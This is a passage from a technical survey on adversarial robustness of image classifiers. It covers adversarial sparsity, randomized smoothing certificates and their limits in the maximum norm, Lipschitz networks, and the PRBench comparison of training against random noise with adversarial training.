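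*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* uses a model in which a perturbation of length ε causes an error when the cosine of its angle to the attack direction exceeds γ/ε, where γ is a fixed threshold. Doubling ε halves the required cosine, so the cap of directions that cause errors looks wider although the boundary hasn't moved. Error rates at different values of ε, or for different networks, therefore reflect distance to the boundary as well as width. Comparing attacks on the same images at the same Euclidean length is safer, because the distance to the nearest error is then the same for every attack.

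An older experiment, by Tabacof and Valle (2015) in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, started from attacked images instead. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two for MNIST and one for ImageNet. They then made 100 noisy copies of each adversarial image and its original at each noise level, using Gaussian noise with 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the attack's pixel changes. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the attack to push all the adversarial images out of their wrong class, and the originals were even more stable.

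These results are compatible with Rossolini's. Tabacof and Valle added noise to the whole attack, while Rossolini's noise at the reference value keeps only a small part of the attack's movement. A broad adversarial region that begins partway along the attack would produce both results. On an image the size of those in the ImageNet test, noise as long as the attack typically moves the image towards a flat boundary by only about 1/380 of the attack's length. An attack that overshoots the boundary by 1% would usually still produce a wrong label after this noise is added. The wrong labels are thus good evidence that adversarial images aren't isolated points, but they could occur even if the adversarial region didn't extend far beyond the boundary.

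### How much freedom an attacker needs

In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) measure the extent of the failing region without starting from a particular attack. They criticise robust accuracy because a defence could remove 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every image and still score zero. Their measure, "adversarial sparsity", is how large a random part of the ball must be before an attack succeeds inside it.

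For the maximum norm, they start at a random corner of the cube, where every value has shifted up or down by the full budget. They put the values in random order, use projected gradient descent to change only the first m, and search for the smallest m that produces an error. For the Euclidean norm, they pick a random direction and widen a cone around it until the attack succeeds. They average over 100 random starts per image and include only images on which an unrestricted attack succeeds.

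On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 0.03, attacking an undefended ResNet-18 required an average of 56.8 free values out of 3,072. So an attacker who controls under 2% of the values can typically cause an error while the rest shift randomly. Attacking adversarially trained networks required between 202 and 277 free values. In the Euclidean test with a budget of 0.5, the average angle was 0.180 radians (about 10 degrees) for the undefended network and more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) for the defended ones.

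Among the defended networks, higher robust accuracy often went with fewer free values. One network with 65.83% robust accuracy needed 202, while another with 47.19% needed 277. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first removes failures on images where few perturbations fool the network. Those images then drop out of the average and leave the harder ones, so the scores of two networks describe different sets of images.

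The measure also detected partial effects that are not visible in robust accuracy. JPEG compression left robust accuracy at 0% under a strong attack but raised the number of free values from 56.8 to 80.9. The Euclidean angle fell slightly, from 0.180 to 0.161, so any protection depends on the norm.

### From free values to a count of failures

Failing corners cluster together, so the number of free values can't be reliably converted into the fraction of corners that fail. Olivier and Raj show that if k failing corners were instead scattered at random among the 2ⁿ corners of a cube with n values, the number of free values would vary roughly like n − log₂ k. Under that assumption, 57 free values would mean that about one corner in 2⁵⁷ fails, or one in 10¹⁷.

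In the flat example, about 4 in a billion random corners fail, so the formula would give 28 free values, but the attacker needs about 319 on average. Olivier and Raj mention a more extreme case, in which the network fails whenever one particular value rises. Half of all corners then fail, so half of the random starts need no free values. The other half need every value up to that one in the order to be free, which is about 1,536 on average. The overall average is 768, which would make this network look far more robust than any they tested. Sparsity therefore measures how much control an attacker needs, and it counts perturbations only under strong assumptions.

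An attacker can also need to control more values simply because the decision boundary is further away. Godfrey and colleagues attacked random subsets of the values in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and left the rest unchanged. Success against a ResNet-50 fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. In the maximum norm, success depended almost entirely on the budget multiplied by the share of values controlled, so controlling a tenth of them at 8/255 worked about as well as controlling all of them at 0.8/255. A linear classifier behaves the same way, because a random tenth of the values supplies about a tenth of the possible shift in the score.

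This affects later uses of the measure. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports that a new training loss raised sparsity for every method tested, at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, and interprets this as fewer attackable points. But moving the boundary away from the images could also raise sparsity at all those budgets. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) counted adversarial directions at right angles to each other within a Euclidean ball, and left the equivalent count for the maximum norm as an open problem.

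## Randomized smoothing: a guarantee computed from noise

Millions of random noise draws can miss a classifier's adversarial examples, but the same kind of draws can prove that a second classifier, built from the first, can't be attacked on a given image. Cohen and colleagues published the tightest possible version of this guarantee for Gaussian noise in 2019, and researchers still use it.

### A vote over noisy copies

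Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ in each value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often on noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest.

A tiny region of errors near x makes the base classifier f attackable but hardly affects the smoothed classifier g, because noisy copies of x almost never land in it. Moving x slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote shares change slowly even where f changes its answer abruptly. A class with a large lead at x therefore stays ahead within some distance of x.

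Suppose f gives class A on a share p_A of the noisy copies, and no other class has a share above p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns A under every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from the flat-boundary formulas. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 80% and 10%, R is 0.125 × (0.84 + 1.28), or about 0.27. If we know only p_A, the other classes can share at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). That gives 0.21 in the example.

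### The worst possible base classifier

The proof is easiest with two classes. An attacker shifts x by δ, and we know only that f classifies at least a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of x as A. Among all classifiers that satisfy this condition, we look for the one that assigns A to the smallest fraction of the noisy copies of x + δ.

This worst f can answer B on a share of at most 1 − p_A around x. To do the most damage, it should answer B at the points that the shift makes most likely. For any point z, the density of the noise around x + δ divided by the density around x is

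exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²).

The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore answers B everywhere beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma uses the same reasoning to find the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.)

For a share p_A of the noisy copies to fall on the A side, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the shift it is nearer by ‖δ‖, and the share of A is

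Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For the worst-case f, A's share of the predictions under noise is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other f gives A at least as large a share, so the guarantee holds whatever the shape of f's decision boundary.

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error. For the smoothed classifier, the expression gives a proven lower bound on that distance.

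R is the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee, because for any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same vote shares would make g change its answer. If f is a linear classifier with two classes, g and f are identical and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

### Sampling the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

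1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent answer as the candidate class A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the answer A.
3. Compute a lower bound p on p_A from this count, using a method that gives too high a bound with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses new draws to avoid bias. A class that wins on the first 100 copies may lead partly by luck, so counting those copies again would inflate its share.

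If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the answer A, p is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, so a thousand wrong answers don't prevent a certificate. If all the copies agree, p is α^(1/n), by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. For 100,000 draws, p is then 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. Even in this best case, the radius grows slowly with the number of draws, as the table shows.

| Draws, all in agreement | Largest plausible share of other answers | Certified radius |
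|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.069% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.0069% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00069% | 4.35σ |

With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 draws, no image can be certified to a radius above 0.95. Stronger noise raises this limit but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. In the 2019 tests on ImageNet, the classifier with σ = 0.25 had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3.0.

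The error level α applies to each image separately, so in a test set of 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with the hardware of the time, so the full CIFAR-10 test set took about 42 hours. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the same procedure with 10,000 draws, which needs a tenth of the computation and lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.20σ.

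Predicting a class without computing a radius takes much less computation. With 100 draws, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 draws, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make abstentions more common, because a perturbation slightly shorter than R may bring the two leading classes close to a tie. The certificate guarantees that the right class still wins the exact vote, but a finite sample may be too small to identify it.

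### Does this need exponentially many draws?

A smoothing certificate doesn't depend on finding adversarial examples for the base classifier. It therefore avoids Sutton and colleagues' objection to noise-based certificates, which is that finding a single error near a flat boundary may take exponentially many draws. That difficulty does affect anyone searching for the base classifier's adversarial examples.

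Suppose an image with 3,072 values lies at a distance e from a flat boundary, and the noise is typically ten times as long as e. Then σ is 0.18e, and each draw crosses the boundary with a probability of about 1.5 in 100 million. A search of 100,000 draws will almost certainly find no errors, but that many matching answers are enough to certify a radius of 3.81σ, or 0.69e. This certificate is correct and covers more than two thirds of the true distance.

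The objection is partly valid if the total length of the noise stays fixed as images get larger. For a photograph with 150,528 values, noise ten times as long as e has a σ of only 0.026e, and 100,000 draws certify a radius of 0.10e. Certifying a radius close to the true distance would take more than 10³⁰⁰ draws.

The remedy is to strengthen the noise instead. With σ at 0.18e again, 100,000 draws certify a radius of 0.69e on an image of any size, but on the photograph the noise is now about 70 times as long as e. The difficulty is now the base classifier rather than the number of draws, because the classifier has to recognise images under very long perturbations. At σ = 0.25, the noise on an ImageNet photograph is about 97 long, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify.

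### From a ball to a cube

The certificate covers a Euclidean ball, while most benchmarks use the maximum norm. In d dimensions, the largest maximum-norm cube that fits inside a ball of radius R extends R/√d from its centre to each face, because its corners are √d times as far from the centre as its faces.

A Euclidean radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore guarantees only 2.3/255 in the maximum norm. On an ImageNet photograph, a radius of 1.0 guarantees 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. Certifying RobustBench's budgets this way would require a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 6.09 on ImageNet. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, σ would have to be at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on ImageNet, and 1.6 is more than the whole range from black to white.

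Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms, and they were right about the L1 norm. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) smoothed with uniform noise from a cube and certified 42% of ImageNet images at an L1 radius of 2, compared with 26% for the best earlier method. Three papers from 2020 found that changing the noise can't help much for the maximum norm.

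### Three barriers

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, study noise drawn independently for each value of an image from the same symmetric distribution. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up the image's values. As in the flat-boundary example, the noise moves this total by about σ√d, while an attacker can move it by εd. An ε of the order of σ/√d is therefore enough to overturn the vote, for any noise distribution of this kind.

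They also give explicit limits. If the two leading classes have shares of 99% and 1%, no noise of this kind can certify more than 7.1σ/√d in the maximum norm. Gaussian noise already certifies 2.3σ/√d, so a better distribution could at most roughly triple that radius. Uniform noise from a cube, the natural choice for this norm, certifies much less. If each value changes by at most b, the certified radius is below 2b/d, which is 0.08/255 for b = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The radius is this small because, with thousands of coordinates, shifting the cube slightly in every coordinate leaves little overlap with the original.

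Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow the noise in different pixels to be dependent, but require the guarantee to hold for every possible base classifier. If the noise around x and around a shifted image x + v were easy to tell apart, some base classifier could use the difference to change the vote. The noise must therefore make every shift in the cube nearly undetectable. At least d/2 of these shifts are mutually perpendicular and have length of order ε√d, so the noise has to spread widely in all of those directions. Its variance must then grow in proportion to ε²d for at least 99% of the pixel values.

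This result describes how fast the required noise grows, but its constant is weak. For an ImageNet photograph with a budget of 8/255 and a gap of 50 percentage points between the two leading classes, the bound requires a typical noise of only 0.61 per value, whereas Gaussian smoothing with those classes at 75% and 25% would need a σ of 18.

Yang, Duan and colleagues point out that large noise per pixel doesn't by itself make a classifier useless. An experiment by Blum and colleagues supports this. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels across and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, certified accuracy in the maximum norm stayed about the same. A classifier can tolerate more noise in an enlarged image because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of it. Cohen and colleagues had made a similar argument about high-resolution photographs.

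Yang, Duan and colleagues rule out useless smoothing directly by requiring that any two images at least 1 apart in the chosen norm remain distinguishable, to some fixed degree, after the noise is added. They then prove that a method using only the vote shares can't certify a maximum-norm radius of a higher order than 1/√d, even if the noise distribution varies from image to image. Gaussian noise already achieves this order.

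The condition is demanding in the maximum norm, although they call it very mild. Two photographs that differ in a single colour value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are a distance of 1 apart, and a sensible classifier doesn't need to tell them apart. The enlarged images break the condition if σ keeps growing with their width, but their certified radius need not shrink. The barrier is therefore less strict for images than it first appears.

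But that doesn't make 8/255 attainable. With vote shares of 75% and 25%, Gaussian smoothing needs a σ of 2.6 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than twice the range from black to white. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels needs a σ of 18, and averaging it in blocks of 7 × 7 pixels reduces the noise to 2.6. Higher resolution at best leaves the problem as hard as on CIFAR-10. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still reports small maximum-norm radii for its method and attributes them to these theoretical limits.

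### Using more than the vote

The barriers apply to methods that treat f as a black box and use only its vote shares under one noise distribution per image. Yang, Duan and colleagues mention an algorithm that extracts more information about the base classifier but is about 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) reviews double sampling, which adds vote shares from a second noise distribution and also requires more computation.

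Another approach reduces the number of dimensions first. Blum and colleagues suggest this for smoothing, and Sutton and colleagues for training with noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds the noise in a low-dimensional space that leaves out directions in which the data hardly vary, so an attacker can't use those directions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces, but its certificates are for the Euclidean norm.

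Limiting how fast a network's scores can change also gives a certificate, without using noise. A network is 1-Lipschitz in a given norm if changing the input by t changes every score by at most t. If the right class's score is higher than the next by a margin m, changing the prediction takes a perturbation of at least m/2, since a perturbation of size t can lower one score by at most t and raise the other by at most t. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs, which certify an image by classifying it once.

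*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) builds networks from units that each compute the maximum-norm distance between their input and a stored vector. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by t changes that distance by at most t, and the same limit holds through every layer. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) generalises this design in SortNet. Neither method has the factor of √d, because neither converts a Euclidean radius to a maximum-norm one.

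### Euclidean certificates in 2025 and 2026

Many smoothing systems now remove noise from the image before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to denoise images, and describes pairing one with an ordinary classifier as the state of the art. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as f. On ImageNet, the method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) beats earlier approaches except those that use diffusion models, and it runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion systems.

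*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, and 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at 2.0 with σ = 0.25. The standard procedure would need about 10¹⁶ matching draws to certify the radius of 2.0, so these figures must come from a different calculation and aren't directly comparable with the others.

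*LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz networks to a billion parameters and objects to smoothing because a certificate may be wrong and each one needs thousands of passes through the network. The first objection is easy to answer because, if all the draws agree, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many draws to keep the same radius, or reduces the radius from 3.81σ to 3.53σ with the original 100,000. The amount of computation is the more serious problem, particularly for a system that must certify every image it receives.

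### Certificates for the maximum norm

In 2020, Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 by smoothing the classifier and dividing the resulting certified radius by √d. This was the best result in their comparison table, and the clean accuracy was 78.8%. Deterministic methods have since done slightly better.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains a network on a mixture of attacks and the layer-by-layer ranges that simple verifiers compute. The network also learns to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher. A verifier then splits each difficult case into smaller ones, spending up to ten minutes per image. The table gives averages over six training runs.

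| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

These are the best results for the usual piecewise-linear networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Lipschitz networks do better, and De Palma suspects that piecewise-linear networks face a fundamental limit in that setting.

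The last two columns are upper and lower bounds on the true robust accuracy, and at 8/255 they are only 1.3 points apart. Attack results alone leave a much wider range of possible values. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher kept 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, but the verifier could not certify any of the first 500 test images.

Getting the proof greatly reduces accuracy. Bartoldson's network, which has no such certificate, labels 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 73.71% under the strongest known attacks. De Palma's certified network gets 55.2% and 36.4%. Nobody can prove that Bartoldson's network is more robust, but it is unless more than half of the images it still classifies correctly under those attacks turn out to be attackable.

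## Training against noise and training against attacks

A designer who expects only random noise may not need certificates or protection from attacks, and can instead train a network for a low probability of failure. PRBench is the largest comparison of training on noise with training against attacks. Its results seem to show that training against attacks protects better against noise, but with mild noise this depends on leaving out the images that each network misclassifies before any noise is added.

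### The case for a failure rate

In 2022, Alexander Robey and colleagues based a training method on Webb and colleagues' idea that many applications can accept a small, known failure rate. Zhang and colleagues add that this remaining risk is easier to manage than a demand for no errors. Robust accuracy can't measure that risk. In their tests, an ordinary network and a noise-trained one both have zero robust accuracy under AutoAttack, although the ordinary network fails 2.7 times as often in mild noise.

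An acceptable threshold depends on how often the network classifies an image. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being misclassified, the system makes an error about every nine hours. Useful thresholds are therefore often very low, which makes them hard to check.

Plain sampling needs about 100 failures to estimate a failure probability to within 10% (one standard error). If the probability is one in a million, that takes about 100 million draws. The adaptive multi-level splitting of Webb and colleagues would ideally reach the same precision with about 32,000 perturbations, in six rounds of about 5,400 each. That figure assumes the moved copies are independent of each other. In practice they stay correlated, and each move takes another pass through the network, so the saving is smaller. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* describes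 later estimators, by Karim Tit and colleagues, as more efficient because they can use information from inside the network.

### Averaging the loss or weighting its tail

A designer can't train directly on the number of failures, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every answer the same, but can train on the loss instead. Every error has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so the failure probability can't exceed the average loss under noise divided by 0.69. For example, if the average loss is 0.05, the failure probability is at most 7.2%.

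Zhang and colleagues put the noise-based methods into one formula:

min over θ of E[ R(J(θ; x + δ, y)) ], with δ drawn from μ.

R reduces the losses from many random perturbations of one image to a single number. (Adversarial training uses the largest loss in the ball.) Researchers have tried three versions of R:

- Noise training uses the mean, which it estimates from one new random perturbation each time the network sees an image.
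- Robey and colleagues use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst share ρ of the losses.
- Tianle Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the entropic value at risk, the smallest value of ln(E[exp(αJ)]/ρ)/α over all positive α. It counts every loss but gives the high ones much more weight.

Suppose an image has a loss of 0.1 under 90% of the noise samples and 3.0 under the other 10%. The mean loss is 0.39 and the maximum is 3.0. With ρ at 20%, the CVaR is 1.55 and the entropic version is 2.61.

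Lowering ρ moves the training objective closer to the worst case, so in theory these methods cover the range between noise training and adversarial training. In practice, they still have to find the high losses by random sampling. PRBench uses 20 draws per image for CVaR, which will almost never include the kind of perturbation an attack finds by following the gradient.

### Noise stability "for free"

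PRBench covers 229 networks, seven datasets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, and 0.03 stands for 8/255, the budget used in adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct under noise of 0.03 | Correct under noise of 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
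| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |

(The CVaR network kept 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, so a test with that attack alone would have made it look fairly robust.)

Adversarial training has the best figures in both noise columns. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability under noise generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest that separate methods aimed at noise may be largely unnecessary in practice. They call this a bold hypothesis and invite others to refute it.

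The flat-boundary formulas explain how a network that loses nearly half its accuracy to attacks can be so stable under noise. For a CIFAR-10 image and a linear score with weights in a random direction, uniform noise of 0.12 causes an error 1% of the time if the smallest successful attack is 0.93/255. If the smallest successful attack is 2/255, the image is still easy to attack within the usual budget, but the noise causes an error less than once in a million draws. Adversarial training at 8/255 is meant to push the boundary much further away than noise resistance requires.

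Noise training does little to raise the size of the smallest successful attack to 8/255. With noise of 8/255, once that size has reached 0.31/255, only about one draw in 740 causes an error, so training has few errors left to learn from. An attacker allowed 8/255 can still make a perturbation about 25 times larger than needed. This fits the score of zero under AutoAttack and Sutton and colleagues' finding that noise training gave little protection against attacks.

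### Images that were wrong from the start

The noise columns in PRBench count only the images that a network classified correctly before noise was added, while the attack columns count the whole test set. The adversarially trained network misclassifies 16.17% of the clean images and the ordinary network 5.15%, so the noise columns leave out about three times as many images for the adversarially trained network.

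Multiplying each noise figure by clean accuracy counts those images as errors. PRBench doesn't publish these products, which are calculated here from its figures for the same ResNet-18.

| Training | Noise of 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
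| Adversarial | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

At 0.03, the order reverses and adversarial training comes last, nine points behind ordinary training. By 0.08 it has overtaken ordinary training, and by 0.10 it has also overtaken uniform noise training, but it only draws level with Gaussian noise training at 0.12.

The products slightly understate accuracy under noise, because noise sometimes corrects a wrong answer. To restore the original order at 0.03, noise would have to correct more than half of the adversarially trained network's mistakes, which is very unlikely when it changes fewer than one in 200 of that network's correct answers. At 0.12 the two leading methods are too close to rank, particularly because the adversarially trained network has more mistakes that noise could correct.

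Zhang and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that a network that sticks to a wrong answer isn't meaningfully robust. They quote another paper's rule that a misclassified image should have a robustness of 0. But that rule supports the products, in which such an image counts as 0, whereas PRBench leaves it out of the average.

PRBench's generalisation gaps, the differences between results on training and test images, also seem to be based on every image. The published gap for the adversarially trained network at 0.03 is 11.4 points. Adding this to the published test figure of 99.63% would give an impossible 111% on training images, whereas adding it to the product, 83.5%, gives a plausible 94.9%.

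A stricter measure leads to the same conclusion. PRBench also reports the share of correctly classified images on which noise of 0.03 causes errors in at most 1% of draws. This share is 89.82% for ordinary training, 94.90% for uniform noise training and 98.01% for adversarial training. If images misclassified without noise are counted as failures, the shares fall to 85.2%, 89.4% and 82.2%.

In stronger noise, the best method depends on the images and the network. The next table gives the same products for noise of 0.12.

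| Images and network | Ordinary | Uniform noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.6% | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large vision transformer | 86.7% | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN), ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 92.9% | 88.1% |
| CINIC-10, ResNet-18 | 1.1% | 18.0% | 60.8% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 45.7% | 48.7% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet-50, ResNet-18 | 69.9% | 70.3% | 58.8% |

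Adversarial training does best by a wide margin on CINIC-10, a larger and more varied relative of CIFAR-10. It does worse than uniform noise training in four of the other five rows. The transformer had been pretrained on other images and withstood strong noise fairly well even with ordinary training. On ImageNet-50, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 17 points, far more than it raises stability.

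The comparison at 0.12 also puts noise training at a disadvantage, because the training used a radius of 8/255, about a quarter of the test noise. A designer who expected noise of 0.12 would presumably train on it, but PRBench includes no network trained that way. Gaussian noise training gives some idea of what stronger training noise could achieve, because the benchmark's Gaussian noise is harsher than its uniform noise at the same radius. The ordinary network does slightly worse under Gaussian noise of 0.10 than under uniform noise of 0.12. The harsher noise may be why Gaussian training held up better in every test above 0.03.

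Adversarial training makes networks much more stable on the images they get right, but it often lowers clean accuracy too much to be worthwhile if mild noise is the only concern. If some inputs come from attackers, Goodfellow's weighted average from the discussion of the norm ball gives a rough estimate of how common attacks must be for adversarial training to be the better choice. When accuracy under noise of 0.03 replaces clean accuracy in that average, adversarial training beats uniform noise training on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 once attacks make up more than 17% of inputs.

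### Methods that aim for both

AT-PR, an earlier hybrid method from some of the PRBench researchers, uses attacks to train for stability under noise. For each training image, it runs projected gradient descent from several starting points and measures how far each error it finds is from the nearest decision boundary. It then trains on the error furthest from the boundary, since this should lie in the widest region of errors. Removing wide regions should reduce the failure probability more than removing narrow ones.

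On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, AT-PR reaches 86.35% clean accuracy and 44.01% under AutoAttack. Under noise of 0.12 its accuracy is 82.4%, counting images it misclassifies without noise as errors, which is three points higher than standard adversarial training. But it takes 160 seconds per epoch, and KL-PGD, a simpler method that Zhang and colleagues added as a diagnostic, does as well in 27. KL-PGD perturbs each image to change the network's output probabilities as much as possible, without using the true label, and then trains on the perturbed images in the usual way. It reaches 87.55% clean accuracy, 44.77% under AutoAttack and 82.9% under noise of 0.12.

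*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, tested AT-PR again and found no such advantage. The corresponding product in its experiments is 74.5% for AT-PR and 75.9% for standard adversarial training. (Its noise figures are well above clean accuracy, so they too must leave out the initial mistakes.)

Its own method draws perturbed images at random, with a density proportional to

exp(0.42 × loss − 0.3 × squared Euclidean distance).

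The method is therefore more likely to draw images that are close to the original and have a high loss. It then weights each image's loss by exp(−β × loss), so that images with the highest losses get less weight.

The theory behind this method describes noise training. If β were also 0.42, the weights would exactly cancel the preference for high losses, and with enough draws per image the network would learn from its average loss under Gaussian noise. In practice β is 0.001, because larger values gave the hardest images almost no weight. With β at 0.001, an image with a loss of 5 still has 99.5% of the weight of an image with zero loss, so the method used in practice is very close to plain adversarial training on randomly sampled attacks.

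The new method gives up a good deal of protection against attacks for a small gain under noise. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, accuracy under projected gradient descent falls from 45.80% with standard adversarial training to 32.53%, while the product for noise of 0.12 rises from 75.9% to 77.0%. Removing the weights lowers the product only to 76.8%, and clean logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training from 2018, reaches 77.4%. The new method does better in stronger noise of 0.20, with 66.5% compared with 63.2% for standard adversarial training and 65.6% for clean logit pairing. It takes about seven minutes per epoch, and the comparison doesn't include noise training, the obvious alternative that needs less computation.

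### Who chooses the noise?

How much each pixel varies doesn't fully specify the noise distribution μ. For the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 weights of +1 or −1, whose smallest attack was 0.83/255, independent uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel causes an error with probability about 10⁻²³. If the noise is instead the sign attack of size 8/255 multiplied by one uniform random number between −1 and 1, each pixel still varies uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255. But the changes no longer cancel, and the error probability is 45%.

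A real disturbance, such as a shadow or a stain on the lens, also changes many pixels together. Tests that use only independent noise may therefore greatly overestimate a classifier's robustness, and the true distribution of disturbances is rarely known.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* responds to this by searching for a harmful distribution. A small network learns a mixture of Gaussian distributions over coarse patterns, which the method enlarges smoothly to the size of the image and squeezes into the norm ball. It trains this network to lower the classifier's margin and then tests the resulting noise on new images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, the classifier stays correct on 97.2% of draws of uniform noise, 95.3% of Gaussian noise and 76.3% of the learned noise. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. (All four figures count only images that the classifier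 first got right.)

The paper presents the learned figure as a conservative estimate of a model's minimum robustness. The figure is lower than the usual estimates, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum. Noise that can adapt to each image should be able to do at least as much harm as noise that can't, because it can also use the same distribution for every image. But at 16/255, the classifier stays correct on 84.2% of draws when the noise adapts to the image and 73.3% when it doesn't. The search for adaptive noise must have missed more harmful distributions, so its result is only an upper bound on robustness, as with a failed attack.

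The true minimum of probabilistic robustness depends on which distributions the assessor allows. If they allow every distribution within the ball, one of them puts all its probability on a single successful attack whenever such an attack exists. The paper proves that the minimum then equals the ideal robust accuracy, so it measures whether errors exist rather than how often noise causes them. To justify a narrower set of distributions, the assessor needs knowledge of the sensor and its surroundings, which no calculation on the classifier can supply.

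A tolerance also needs a justification, and Mu and Lim point out that no finite sample can verify that an image meets it. For example, PRBench tests its 1% tolerance by making 100 draws per image and passing an image with at most one failure, so an image with a true failure rate of 3% passes about once in five tests.

If the tolerance lets a classifier fail with probability p on each random draw, an attacker who can only guess at random can succeed at least once in N independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At a tolerance of 1%, at least one of 100 tries succeeds 63% of the time, so limiting the number of tries matters as much as the tolerance. The attacker may also be able to choose the image. Under noise of 0.03, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network fails on 2.4% of draws on average, but on about 90% of images it fails at most once in 100 draws. Most of the failures come from the other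 10% of images, so an attacker would start with those.

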